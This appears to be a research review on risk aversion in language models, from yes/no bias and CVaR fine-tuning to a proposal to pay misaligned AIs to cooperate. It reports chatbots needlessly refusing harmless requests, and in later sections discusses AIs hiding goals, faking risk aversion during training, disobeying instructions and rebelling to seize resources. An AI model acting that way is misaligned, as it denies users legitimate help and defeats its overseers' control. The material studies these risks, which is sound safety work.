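In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey asks. The models instead leaned towards "no", even when "no" meant agreement. In English, replacing the neutral labels A and B with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

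Newer models vary more. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether they approved of a course of action and, separately, whether they opposed it. Scores ran from −1 (always "no" to both questions) to +1 (always "yes" to both). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 with reasoning turned off, although fewer of its answers were usable than planned. Huang also varied which option came first, and attributed −0.70 of this score to the word "no" and −0.21 to the order of the options. With reasoning turned on, the score moved 0.70 closer to zero.

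GPT-5.6-Luna scored close to zero on the same test. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, the model favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 on a similar scale. Recent models therefore don't have a general tendency to say "no". Huang's dilemmas contrast the greater good with moral rules, not action with inaction, so they don't show whether these models still favour doing nothing.

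Huang also had models state their decisions in their own words, and another model recorded which option they chose. The models being tested chose an option in 97.5% of their answers, and their choices agreed well with their numerical ratings of each option. The same method would improve the deer test, since an answer such as "I would tell my friend to go ahead" makes the choice clear without using either word.

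### Needless refusals

Most people encounter a chatbot's preference for inaction when it refuses a harmless request. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of online advice, describes preference training as one plausible source of chatbots' hedging and avoidance of harm. A simple calculation shows how preference training could make chatbots refuse too often.

Suppose that a request has probability p of being harmful. Answering a harmful request costs H, and refusing a harmless one costs R. Answering then has an expected cost of pH, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p)R. Refusing is cheaper when

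p > R / (R + H)

If answering a harmful request and refusing a harmless one are equally bad, the model should refuse when a request is more than 50% likely to be harmful. If raters penalise a harmful answer nine times as heavily as a needless refusal, the threshold falls to 10%, and at 99 times as heavily it falls to 1%.

If 50 of 1,000 requests that look alike are harmful, the model should answer all of them at a ratio of nine and refuse all of them at a ratio of 99, even though 950 are harmless. The model is risk-neutral in both cases because it minimises the average loss, but an observer who saw only the refusals might call it risk-averse.

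A reward can learn this threshold from comparisons, because a rater comparing an answer with a refusal usually doesn't know what the user will do with the information and has to weigh the possible outcomes. If she thinks a harmful answer would be 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, she prefers the refusal for all 1,000 requests, and the fitted reward favours refusing. If she instead learned which users had caused harm and judged each case by its result, she would prefer the refusal for only 50 requests, and the reward would favour answering, just as the warehouse robot's reward favoured the fast corner.

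The instructions to raters also affect the threshold. In half of the Anthropic comparisons that Siththaranjan and colleagues used, raters picked the more harmless answer. Refusing is almost always more harmless, so in that half R is effectively zero and there is no reason to answer a request that might be harmful. The balance depends on the other half, where raters picked the more helpful answer, and on how the developer combines the two.

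Making a model better at recognising harmful requests can reduce needless refusals without lowering the penalty for harm. Suppose the model learns to split the same 1,000 requests into 900 with a 0.5% chance of harm and 100 with a 45.5% chance. At the 1% threshold, it now answers the 900 and refuses the 100. Needless refusals fall from 950 to about 55, while it answers four or five harmful requests. A fall in refusals between two versions of a chatbot may therefore reflect better judgement about requests, a smaller penalty for harm, or both.

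Recent models still refuse some harmless questions. Huang's 20 dilemmas all come from earlier research and require only a moral judgement, yet some companies' models refused to answer two of them, both about veterinary decisions. Huang left these two out of the main comparison. Two dilemmas are too few to estimate how often chatbots refuse harmless requests, but they show that a topic can trigger a refusal even when the answer is unlikely to help anyone do harm.

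### What developers say about over-caution

OpenAI and Anthropic both now tell their models that refusing has downsides. *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, discusses when to give a model clear rules and when to rely on its judgement. In the calculation above, a model following a rule against a whole topic ignores p, while a model using judgement estimates p for each request. Anthropic writes that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, and that the risk of Claude being overly cautious is "just as real" as the risk of it being harmful. It wants Claude to weigh possible harms against benefits, including educational, creative, economic and emotional value.

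This implies that R is greater than zero but doesn't determine how large R should be relative to H. Two risks can be equally real even if one mistake is a hundred times as bad as the other, so raters who all agreed with Anthropic's statement could still refuse at very different thresholds.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, gave three aims: to release models that are useful to people, to prevent them from causing serious harm, and to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. The third aim could lower the threshold for refusing, because a harmful answer can lead to a lawsuit or a news story, whereas a needless refusal usually does the company very little harm, even if it does the user a lot.

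OpenAI said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) that it meant the Model Spec to cover every reason for its models to refuse. By that standard, a refusal for any other reason is a mistake. The same update described refusing to discuss a topic as "itself a form of agenda", according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. These documents state what the companies intend, and they affect a learned reward only if the people or programs that compare answers apply them, for instance by marking down a refusal that the guidance doesn't support.

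### When doing nothing is the riskier choice

Refusing can be dangerous for the person who asked. Suppose a needless refusal does 1 point of harm in 99% of cases, because the user is annoyed and looks elsewhere. In the remaining 1%, it does 1,000 points of harm, because someone who has taken too much of a medicine doesn't find out in time. The average harm is then about 11 points. If a harmful answer does 99 points of harm, the probability of a harmful answer above which the model should refuse rises from 1% to 10%. Raters who think of a refusal as a minor nuisance would set this threshold far too low.

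Lee and colleagues' surgery example shows how omission bias differs from risk aversion. A model with omission bias might advise a patient to go ahead with an operation that is already scheduled, but advise an identical patient with no operation scheduled not to arrange one, even though the medical risks are the same for both.

Suppose that the operation gives the patient ten more years for certain. Without it, the patient has an even chance of 22 more years or none, which averages 11. A risk-neutral adviser recommends against the operation. An adviser with constant absolute risk aversion and α = 0.1 per year recommends it, because this adviser considers the gamble only as good as about 5.9 certain years.

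| Adviser | Operation not yet scheduled | Operation already scheduled |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Don't arrange it | Cancel it |
| Risk-averse | Arrange it | Let it go ahead |
| Strong omission bias | Don't arrange it | Let it go ahead |

For the patient without an appointment, omission bias leads to the riskier option. An evaluator who asked only about that patient could not tell omission bias from risk neutrality, or from risk aversion if they asked only about the other patient. A test should also state the odds in both versions, because unknown odds can make the answers harder to interpret. Lee and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Ritov and Baron in which ambiguity about a vaccine's risks made people more reluctant to vaccinate.

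Tests with gambles can have the same problem. A model that declines a bet, or stakes none of its $10, has avoided risk but also left things as they were. An experimenter could separate the two by changing what the model starts with. In one version, it has $40 and can spend it on an even chance of $100 or nothing. In the other, it already owns that chance and can sell it for $40. A model that refuses to buy but agrees to sell is risk-averse, while one that refuses both prefers to do nothing, even when that means keeping the gamble.

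## When does writing caution into the training objective help?

Developers can build caution into the training objective instead of relying on raters to supply it. Training can maximise CVaR, the average reward over a set fraction of the worst cases, or give each answer the lowest score it gets from several reward models. Comparing these methods with ordinary preference learning gives an idea of how much caution learned from raters could help.

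Explicit caution should help most where losses are rare but severe, where training exploits errors in the learned reward, or where mistakes are irreversible. It is less useful when the reward is correct and complete. Maximising the average of such a reward already weights every danger correctly, unless the user is risk-averse in the reward itself.

### Rare but severe losses

The earlier warehouse robot learned to cut a corner even though this brings down a shelf once in 100 runs. With 1,000 comparisons, the fitted scores were about 5.2 for the time saving, 0 for the slow route and −1.6 for the accident, so cutting the corner scored 5.13 on average.

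A robot that maximises CVaR over the worst 1% of runs values the corner at −1.6 and takes the slow route. At that level, its reward only has to rank an accident below the slow route, and the comparisons do show that ranking. The protection is fragile, because the robot cuts the corner again if CVaR covers more than about the worst 1.3% of runs.

The robot would also take the slow route if an accident were really worth −2 instead of −1,000, even though the corner would then be the better choice, with a true average of 0.97. Using a small CVaR fraction is therefore a bet that rare bad outcomes are worse than the reward indicates. If the reward scores only the action, the corner gets 4.6 every time, so there is no spread to penalise and CVaR changes nothing.

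Asking raters about gambles with stated odds would correct the accident's score itself. An ordinary robot would then avoid the corner only if the accident were bad enough to justify avoiding it.

### Errors that a strong optimiser exploits

Suppose a developer fits three reward models to the same comparisons from different random starting points. They agree about answer B but not about answer A:

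| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5 |

Ranking by average score puts A first, while ranking by lowest score puts B first. The average is the right criterion for a risk-neutral user if each model is equally likely to be correct. More generally, if p is the chance that model 3 is right about A, and A is worth 8.5 if model 3 is wrong, then A's expected value is 8.5 − 7.5p. This exceeds B's expected value when p is below about 44%.

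Optimisation makes the choice of rule matter more. Suppose that 5 in every 10,000 answers get scores like A's and the rest are much like B. Four of the five have a flaw that makes models 1 and 2 score them too high, and one is an excellent answer that model 3 scores too low. These five are worth only 2.5 on average.

Ten candidates include an answer like A only about 0.5% of the time, so either rule works well. With 10,000 candidates, the figure is more than 99%. A system that picks the highest average then nearly always chooses an answer worth 2.5 on average, when one worth about 5 was available. Ranking candidates by their lowest score avoids this, but also rejects the rare excellent answer.

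The lowest-score rule works only if the models share a zero point, which comparisons don't determine. Model 3 would fit its data equally well with 10 points added to every score. A's lowest score would then be 8 and B's would still be 5, so the rule would pick A. Averaging would still rank the two answers the same way. A developer therefore has to align the models' scores first, for instance by shifting each model's scores to average zero on the same set of answers.

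*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) applies similar reasoning to written rewards. It treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the environments she had in mind. If a robot meets terrain she never considered, such as lava, many rewards fit that evidence, and a robot that plans for the worse ones avoids the lava.

In 2023, researchers tried the idea on language models, using groups of reward models called ensembles. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues) found that using the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, reduced exploitation of the reward models' errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues) found that ensembles did not eliminate it, because the models often made the same mistakes. If all three models overrate long, flattering answers, both rules in the example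 will choose those answers. Caution learned from raters doesn't help here either, since a single reward model doesn't show where it is wrong.

### Irreversible mistakes

The same scores show why irreversibility matters. Suppose A and B are now two settings for a machine that will run for ten days, and the scores are points per day. Each model is equally likely to be right, and the operator learns which after the first day.

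If the operator can always switch, she should start with A. She expects 6 points on the first day. On each of the other nine days, she gets the better setting's score under whichever model is correct. That score is 9, 8 or 5.5, which averages 7.5, so her expected total is 73.5.

If A is permanent, choosing it gives an expected total of 60, while starting with B and switching to A if model 1 or 2 turns out to be right gives 72.7. The operator should start with the safer setting even though she is risk-neutral, because it leaves her free to use what she learns.

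An agent that planned for what it would learn about its reward could work out when to be cautious from the average reward alone. Most trained agents don't expect to learn more about their reward, so a penalty for uncertainty can serve as a rough substitute for that planning. Raters could also teach an agent to avoid irreversible actions, but only if they can recognize them, which may be difficult from a clip of a second or two.

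### Training on the worst-scoring answers

A simple way to make a language model risk-averse is to train it mainly on its failures. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, had models continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity. They first trained each model to imitate positive or non-toxic text. Then, in each round of reinforcement learning, GPT-2 continued 128 prompts and a classifier scored the results.

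For the first 30 rounds, the model learned from all 128 continuations. The researchers then gradually dropped the best-scoring ones until only the worst 40% remained for reviews and the worst 20% for comments. They did this gradually because a model trained only on failures has no successes to learn from. The final fractions applied only to about the last 5% of rounds.

The table compares this method with ordinary training with the same classifiers. Higher scores are better, and the hardest prompts are those the classifier scored worst before the model continued them.

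| Task and model | Hardest prompts, ordinary | Hardest prompts, risk-averse | All prompts, ordinary | All prompts, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 | −0.44 | – | – |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | −1.11 | 1.01 | 1.24 |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 | 2.06 | – | – |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 2.56 | 2.83 | 4.29 | 4.58 |

The averages over all prompts come from one run each. Their rise is surprising because no risk-averse policy can have a higher average than the policy that maximizes it, so ordinary training must have stopped short of that maximum. The improvement probably came from extra training on hard prompts. Each prompt gets one continuation per round, so the worst-scoring part of a batch probably contains many answers to hard prompts, not just unlucky answers to easy ones. A developer might get much of the benefit without any risk measure by sampling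 hard prompts more often.

The experiment also can't show whether the method prevents exploitation of the reward, because the same classifiers were used to train and grade the models. In one example, the prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continues by calling the acting fantastic. The continuation scores well but makes little sense as a review. The classifiers learned from labelled texts, not from comparisons, so the study tests a cautious objective but not a reward learned from preferences.

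The method has drawbacks too. On film reviews, GPT-2's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed set of texts, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. The schedule also discards about a quarter of the continuations for film reviews and more than a third for Wikipedia comments, after the model has used computing time to write them.

### One model with an adjustable risk level

Chaudhary and colleagues' method requires a new model for each level of caution. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, instead trained a single model that takes the risk level as an input. They used another formula for CVaR over the worst fraction c of scores Z:

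CVaR(Z) = max over η of { η − (1/c) E[max(η − Z, 0)] }

The best threshold η separates the worst fraction c of scores from the rest. Scores above it don't affect the value, and each point by which a score falls below it counts 1/c times. In each round, the researchers draw prompts and risk levels at random, and the model writes several answers for each pair. A small network predicts the threshold, and training then adjusts both the network and the model. Because this method compares answers to the same prompt, it penalises spread among those answers. That is closer to risk aversion than giving the model extra practice on hard prompts.

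Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, training converges to a point where small changes no longer help, though this may not be the best solution. They also bound how far the model can fall short of the best result at risk levels between those used in training. If the training levels are at most h apart and the model is within ε of the best result at each, it is within ε + 2Lh at any level between them, where L is a constant that depends on the problem.

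In their main experiments, they trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, at fractions of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and tested it in between. For comparison, they used Chaudhary and colleagues' method to train separate models for fixed fractions. The table shows average scores over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers:

| Model trained for | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Positive reviews, worst 20% | Positive reviews, worst 80% |
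|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| The tested fraction, one model each | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Any fraction, one adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model nearly matched the separate ones while adding only about 1% more parameters. Giving the untrained model a risk level in its prompt worked much worse, with a harmlessness score of 0.98 on the worst 20%. Gemma 4, a language model used as a judge, chose the separate models over the adjustable one on harmlessness in 52 to 56% of comparisons.

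The film review results show the expected trade-off. The model trained for the worst 10% did much better on its worst answers than the one trained for the worst 90%, but less well on the broader average. But the standard deviations are about 0.25, so the size of the trade-off is very uncertain. For harmlessness, the more cautious model did better on both measures. That score measures only harm, so a model could do well by giving evasive answers, and the test would not detect the drawback of caution, which is the loss of helpfulness.

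### Pessimism about rarely compared behaviour

A reward can also be unreliable because raters saw few examples of some behaviour. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, track this uncertainty for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. They describe a recording's chance of beating an average one with a beta distribution, which works much like a running count of wins and losses. With no prior information, a recording that wins 3 of 4 comparisons has an estimated chance of 67%, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. After 300 wins in 400, the estimate is 75% and the standard deviation is 2 points.

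The researchers combine these distributions with the Bradley–Terry model to calculate rewards, then train a network to predict the mean and variance of the reward at each step. The agent estimates the distribution of its returns and chooses actions that maximise CVaR. Estimated returns have a wide spread for behaviour that appears in few comparisons, so the agent tends to avoid such behaviour.

They tested the method on two simulated robots, Ant and Swimmer, whose direct route crossed a region with random disturbances. A program generated the preferences. The table shows returns averaged over four training runs, with higher (less negative) numbers being better:

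| Method | Ant, average | Ant, worst 10% | Swimmer, average | Swimmer, worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference learning | −1,815 | −3,092 | −2,822 | −4,513 |
| Ensemble of reward models, risk-averse | −1,677 | −2,592 | −2,791 | −3,792 |
| Uncertainty-aware reward, average objective | −1,768 | −2,635 | −2,575 | −4,070 |
| Uncertainty-aware reward, CVaR objective | −1,896 | −2,215 | −2,913 | −3,498 |

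The last two rows give the clearest estimate of how much caution lowers the average return, because those methods differ only in the objective. For Ant, CVaR improved the worst 10% of returns by 420 points and lowered the average by 128. For Swimmer, it improved the worst 10% by 572 and lowered the average by 338. The uncertainty-aware reward alone improved both measures over ordinary preference learning, so part of the method's benefit does not require a lower average.

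Ensembles are still a strong alternative to the full method. On both robots, a risk-averse ensemble had a higher average return but lower worst returns. In three mazes with noisy regions, the full method had the highest worst-case returns, but they varied greatly between runs. In the first maze, they averaged −17 with a standard deviation of 59.

The experiments favour the method because the dangerous paths in them are also rare. The random disturbances make recordings from the risky region more varied, so each kind of path appears in fewer comparisons. In other settings, the safest behaviour may be the rare one. If most recordings show drivers who speed, the reward estimates will be most uncertain for the few careful drivers, and this kind of pessimism could favour speeding.

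Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned two language models on comparisons that put safety first, and reported that the method reduced harmful answers. They argue that harmful sentences are uncertain because they are rare in the data. By the same argument, the method should also discourage unusual answers that are harmless and useful.

### What risk aversion costs in data

Theorists measure how fast such methods learn by their cumulative regret. In each training episode, regret is the gap between the best policy's risk-adjusted value and that of the policy in use, and cumulative regret is the sum of these gaps. If the sum grows with the square root of the number of episodes, the average gap shrinks towards zero.

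*RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that sees only which of two whole episodes is better, so it can't tell how much each step contributed. The paper proves that the learner can still optimise either the risk of the whole episode or nested risk, which is applied at each step, provided that the policy can depend on the agent's history. These objectives can differ greatly. Suppose a robot makes two deliveries, each worth 1 point with 90% probability and nothing otherwise. The worst 10% of whole episodes average 0.9 points, because the robot rarely fails twice. If the robot instead considers only the worst 10% of outcomes at each step, it values each delivery at zero, so it would give up both for any sure gain.

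Zhao and colleagues prove that regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes for both nested and whole-episode risk. With nested risk, learning is slower if the agent rarely reaches some relevant state, and they construct cases where no algorithm can avoid this. With whole-episode risk, the regret bound grows in proportion to 1/c. In simulations, including one of a running robot, their algorithm had lower regret than the alternatives. These experiments used artificial preferences, and the main one had only four states.

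Learning with nested risk takes far more data when episodes are long. Chen and colleagues prove that, in the hardest cases, regret grows by a factor of at least c^(−(H−1)/2) for an episode of H steps. With c = 10% and ten steps, the factor is about 32,000, and the agent could need about a billion times as many episodes to reach the same average gap as a risk-neutral learner. This is because the objective can depend on what happens after nine bad outcomes in a row, which occurs once in a billion episodes if each outcome has a 10% chance.

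Wrong labels add to the cost. Ni and Lai consider an adversary who flips up to m labels during K episodes. If their algorithm knows m and the chances of each outcome, its regret grows, apart from logarithmic factors and smaller terms, like

(d/κ)√(K/c) + dm/(κc)

where d is the number of features in the reward and κ is a lower bound on how strongly choices respond to differences in reward. Going from the plain average (c = 1) to the worst 10% multiplies the first term by about 3 and the second by 10. Risk aversion therefore makes bad labels more harmful relative to the ordinary difficulty of learning.

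The algorithm limits the damage by giving less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood features, where a single label has the most influence. It sets each weight before receiving the label. In a simulated two-step task with 6,000 episodes, 20 flipped labels and c = 20%, regret was about 2,600 to 2,700 across four kinds of attack, and about twice as high without the weights. A version that ignored the possibility of flipped labels sometimes did better than the weighted one, but its estimates were falsely precise. With 80 flipped labels, the true reward fell outside its stated range in every trial.

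### Avoiding drift without a reward model

Some methods that researchers call risk-aware guard against a different danger. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adapts DPO, which needs no separate reward model, to keep the model from drifting too far from its starting version and losing abilities.

A token-level version of DPO also measures drift at each token, meaning each word or piece of a word, by averaging the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Zhang and colleagues replace that average with CVaR or entropic risk and add up the results over the answer. Their loss is

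−log σ(u − δ)

where σ is the logistic function, u is the usual DPO difference in rewards between the preferred and rejected answers, and δ is β times the drift on the rejected answer minus the drift on the preferred one.

On film reviews and Anthropic's chatbot comparisons, their models generally drifted less than those trained with earlier methods and predicted raters' choices about as well or better. On AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, the best version won 55.7% of comparisons against a version of GPT-4 after a correction for length, compared with 44.7% for ordinary DPO. But the judge, an open model with 12 billion parameters, preferred answers from a model with at most 2.8 billion parameters to GPT-4's, which casts doubt on its judgement.

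None of these tests measures risk aversion, and a penalty on drift can preserve recklessness as well as caution.

### Choosing the risk level

All the CVaR methods require someone to choose the fraction c. Liu and colleagues found no generally accepted procedure for choosing it in any field. Organisations usually follow regulations or compare several values, and studies of energy systems often use 1 to 10%. An adjustable model makes it easier to try different values but doesn't show which is right.

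The choice of c affects how many answers the model learns from, as well as the balance between average and worst results. With c = 1%, a batch of 128 answers provides only one or two. Those may be the worst answers, or just the ones that the reward model misjudged most badly. When Chaudhary and colleagues lowered the fraction from 40% to 20% on film reviews, the average score rose from 1.57 to 1.76, which alone would favor the smaller fraction, but perplexity also rose, from 46.3 to 48.6.

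An adjustable level can also make a model less safe, since a user could choose a larger fraction to get less careful answers. Liu and colleagues recommend that developers limit the range for medical, legal and emergency uses and record the levels people choose. Caution learned from raters has no such setting, so if it is too strong for fiction or too weak for medical advice, the developer has to collect new comparisons or add an explicit adjustment.

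## Does learned caution carry over to new situations?

Developers train agents in settings where mistakes do little harm, such as a simulator where a lander can crash a thousand times or a test where a language model gambles with imaginary money. Caution matters most when a mistake would have serious consequences, but agents can't safely practise in those situations. Developers therefore depend on caution carrying over from training to situations where the stakes are higher, the decisions take an unfamiliar form, or the agent takes real actions instead of giving answers.

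### Preferences about outcomes and habits of behaviour

Whether caution carries over should depend on what the agent learned. Suppose a lander falls at 10 metres per second and its engine can slow it by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10 metres to stop. One agent has learned to dislike hard landings and works out when to brake. Another has learned to fire the engine 10 metres above the ground, regardless of the outcome. Both land this craft softly. A heavier craft slows by only 2.5 metres per second every second, so it needs 20 metres. The first agent brakes earlier, but the second still starts at 10 metres and hits the ground at about 7 metres per second. An agent that has learned to prefer slow movement can fail in the same way, for instance when a robot has to cross a railway line and moving slowly keeps it on the tracks for longer.

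A preference about outcomes can extend to new situations as long as the agent predicts the outcomes correctly. But the training data may not determine what the agent prefers in those situations. Suppose one agent has CARA utility with α = 0.01 per dollar at all amounts. Another has the same utility curve up to $100, but above that every further dollar adds as much utility as the hundredth did. The two agree about every gamble with prizes up to $100, so training data limited to those gambles can't distinguish them. Yet the first would take a sure $400 over an even chance of $1 million, while the second would gamble.

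No training example below $100 can distinguish these two agents, so the result depends on which curve a neural network learns more easily. Forethought suggests that CARA is more likely to hold far outside the training range because its formula is simple, but concedes that it is hard to predict which goals are simpler for a network. If a model's choices don't fit any utility function well, it has no stable curve to extend.

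### Small bets and absurd refusals

If a utility curve does extend from small stakes to large ones, the results can be absurd. Rabin's calibration argument shows why. Suppose an agent refuses an even bet to lose $100 or win $105 at every level of wealth w. Winning $105 must then add less utility than losing $100 removes. Since utility is concave, the last dollar won adds no more than the average dollar won, and the first dollar lost removes no more than the last one. So, writing u′ for the utility of one more dollar,

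105 × u′(w + 105) < 100 × u′(w − 100)

The two wealth levels are $205 apart, so each extra $205 of wealth reduces the value of a further dollar to at most 100/105 of what it was.

Let a dollar at the agent's present wealth be worth 1. The first $205 it wins adds at most 205, the next $205 at most 205 × 100/105, and so on. These terms add up to 205 × 21 = 4,305, however large the prize. Losses grow in the opposite direction, since each further $205 lost removes at least 5% more utility than the one before. Fifteen such steps, or $3,075, remove at least

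205 × (1.05¹⁵ − 1) / 0.05 ≈ 4,424

The agent must therefore refuse a 50/50 bet between losing $3,075 and winning any sum, however large. Rabin's tighter calculation lowers the loss to $2,000.

Few people who refuse the small bet would turn down an even chance of winning a billion dollars or losing $3,075, so a single utility curve over wealth cannot explain both choices. A reward fitted to raters' refusals of small gambles could therefore rate large gambles as worse than not betting, even when the same raters would gladly accept them. A developer who wants the reward to match people's choices at high stakes has to ask them about gambles of that size.

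A CARA agent refuses every 50–50 bet in which it could lose more than (ln 2)/α, however much it could win. At α = 0.01, that limit is about $69.

### Paying an AI to cooperate

*Risk-Averse AIs*, a June 2026 Forethought paper by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes using such refusals as a safety measure. They worry that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might rebel by escaping human control and seizing resources. If the AI is risk-neutral in resources and thinks a rebellion has an even chance of winning it the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to make cooperation more attractive. A risk-averse AI would settle for much less.

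Forethought's proposal concerns risk aversion over resources the AI controls, such as money and computing power, whereas training on CVaR makes an agent averse to spread in its training score. Under the proposal, the AI may value anything, including paperclips, as long as it values each additional unit of resources less than the last.

Let q be the chance of a successful rebellion, as the AI sees it, and p the chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. With the utility function 1 − exp(−αx), which gives the same choices as the earlier CARA formula, even limitless wealth has a utility of at most 1. Rebelling is therefore worth at most q, and cooperating is worth p(1 − exp(−αx)). The AI prefers to cooperate if

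x > −(1/α) ln(1 − q/p)

With α = 0.01, q = 50% and p = 51%, an offer of $394 is enough. If the AI thinks payment is 90% likely, about $81 is enough. The $394 can be spread over time. If the AI discounts future money at 10% a year, it is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

The target range for α is broad. An AI with α 10,000 times smaller would require about $3.94 million, which Thornley and MacAskill think could still be worth paying for the labour of a very capable AI. But an AI that is too risk-averse may prefer a small, nearly certain gain from stealing to a larger, less certain payment for cooperating. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. At α = 0.01 it cooperates, but above about 0.07 it steals, because it values $10 more than half as highly as $394 and is almost twice as likely to get it.

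### Objections to the proposal

The deal fails if the AI considers a successful rebellion at least as likely as payment. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an extremely powerful AI might rebel for this reason. They hope to make deals with earlier, weaker AIs, which could reveal their misalignment and help make later AIs safe.

A reader of Forethought's newsletter asked whether this would remove warning shots, the failed rebellions that could alert people before an AI is strong enough to win. MacAskill replied that an AI which proved its misalignment in exchange for payment would have a similar effect without the damage. A commenter in an online discussion of Forethought's proposal doubted this, arguing that people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than complex laboratory evidence. Thornley suggested a simple demonstration in which anyone with access to the AI could give it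 some money, promise not to punish it, and tell it to donate the money to a particular charity. A misaligned AI would spend it on something else. Sceptics could still attribute that to an ordinary malfunction, as they could with a failed takeover that did little harm.

The same commenter worried that risk-averse schemers, AIs that hide their real goals, might be too cautious to do anything, including accept a deal. Thornley thought an offer of $1,000 with few conditions would easily persuade one to reveal itself. That is right for a CARA agent that trusts the offer, but less clear for an agent that has learned to avoid anything unusual, because confessing to its developers for money would be very unusual.

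Another objection is that useful work requires risk. An AI that helps run a large company can't refuse every bet that might lose $70. Thornley and MacAskill reply that the AI would be risk-averse only about its own resources. Hedge fund traders are mostly risk-averse about their own money too, and their employers design bonuses that make them take more risk with the fund's money. This answer requires the AI to distinguish its own resources from the company's, which an experiment can test.

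A risk-averse AI might also disobey instructions that make a catastrophe slightly more likely. Thornley and MacAskill answer that payment would let the AI soften a catastrophe, by its own standards, and that it would care about this almost as much as about preventing one. Suppose that following an instruction multiplies the chance of catastrophe by k, and that the AI would have probability s of still receiving and spending its pay if a catastrophe occurred. If it disobeys, it gets no pay. Obeying therefore multiplies the chance of a catastrophe that it cannot soften by k(1 − s), and it obeys if

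k < 1 / (1 − s)

At s = 50%, the AI tolerates a doubling of the risk, and at s = 90%, a tenfold increase. But if the initial risk is tiny, an instruction might multiply it by a thousand, and the AI would obey only if s were above 99.9%. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining CARA with the goal of maximising human welfare without other constraints.

An intelligent AI might also reason its way out of risk aversion. With many kinds of utility, an agent that refuses a favourable bet once would accept a thousand independent copies of it, because the total is very likely to be positive. Copies of one AI might therefore agree to gamble together. CARA agents have no such incentive. For independent gambles X and Y,

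E[exp(−α(X + Y))] = E[exp(−αX)] × E[exp(−αY)]

so the certainty equivalent of the two together is the sum of their separate certainty equivalents. If a bet is worth less than nothing to the agent, a thousand copies are worth a thousand times less than nothing.

The commenter thought that transfer was probably the most important disagreement, and found it somewhat implausible that risk aversion would carry over in a badly misaligned AI. Thornley replied that he wasn't confident it would either, and that it is hard to be confident about this for any safety property. He thinks the chances are high enough to justify larger experiments, partly because trainers can grade the choices accurately, since a CARA agent's decisions don't depend on its existing wealth. He also thinks models can learn risk aversion quickly. In an earlier experiment, a single pass through 32 examples made GPT-4o choose risk-aversely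 and describe itself as risk-averse. However, a trait learned from 32 examples may be shallow, and later training might remove it just as quickly.

An AI that already has hidden goals could fake risk aversion during training. Thornley and MacAskill hope to instil risk aversion before the AI is able to fake it. They also suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes up to $100,000, though they acknowledge that even these gambles are very different from a real chance to take over the world.

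### From $100 to astronomical stakes

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (July 2026), Kristina Zhang and colleagues, including Thornley, tested transfer across a much wider range of imaginary stakes. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes up to $100, using CARA with α = 0.01 as the target, and tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Because such sums would exceed the world economy, they prompted the model to treat them as correspondingly huge quantities of resources. One option, labelled "Cooperate" in the analysis, gave a higher chance of a smaller prize, and another, labelled "Rebel", gave a lower chance of a larger one.

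The researchers compared four ways of changing the model's choices. Two were supervised tuning on worked answers and DPO. Tie training was supervised tuning that included questions in which the best options were exactly equal in value. Activation steering left the model's weights alone and added a fixed pattern to its internal activity while it ran. A workshop abstract of *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* gives slightly different rates:

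| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes, paper | Safe choices, workshop abstract |
|---|---|---|
| No training on gambles | 2% | 2.45% |
| Supervised tuning | 70% | 65% |
| Tie training | 70% | 67% |
| DPO | 52% | 46% |
| Activation steering | 39% | Poor on Qwen and Gemma, better on Llama |

Qwen3-8B was already a finished chat model, but any caution it had learned from its ordinary training hardly showed at these stakes. Training it on small gambles then made a large difference, and similar training had similar effects on two other sizes of Qwen and on Gemma and Llama models. The training did not significantly lower scores on a test of general knowledge.

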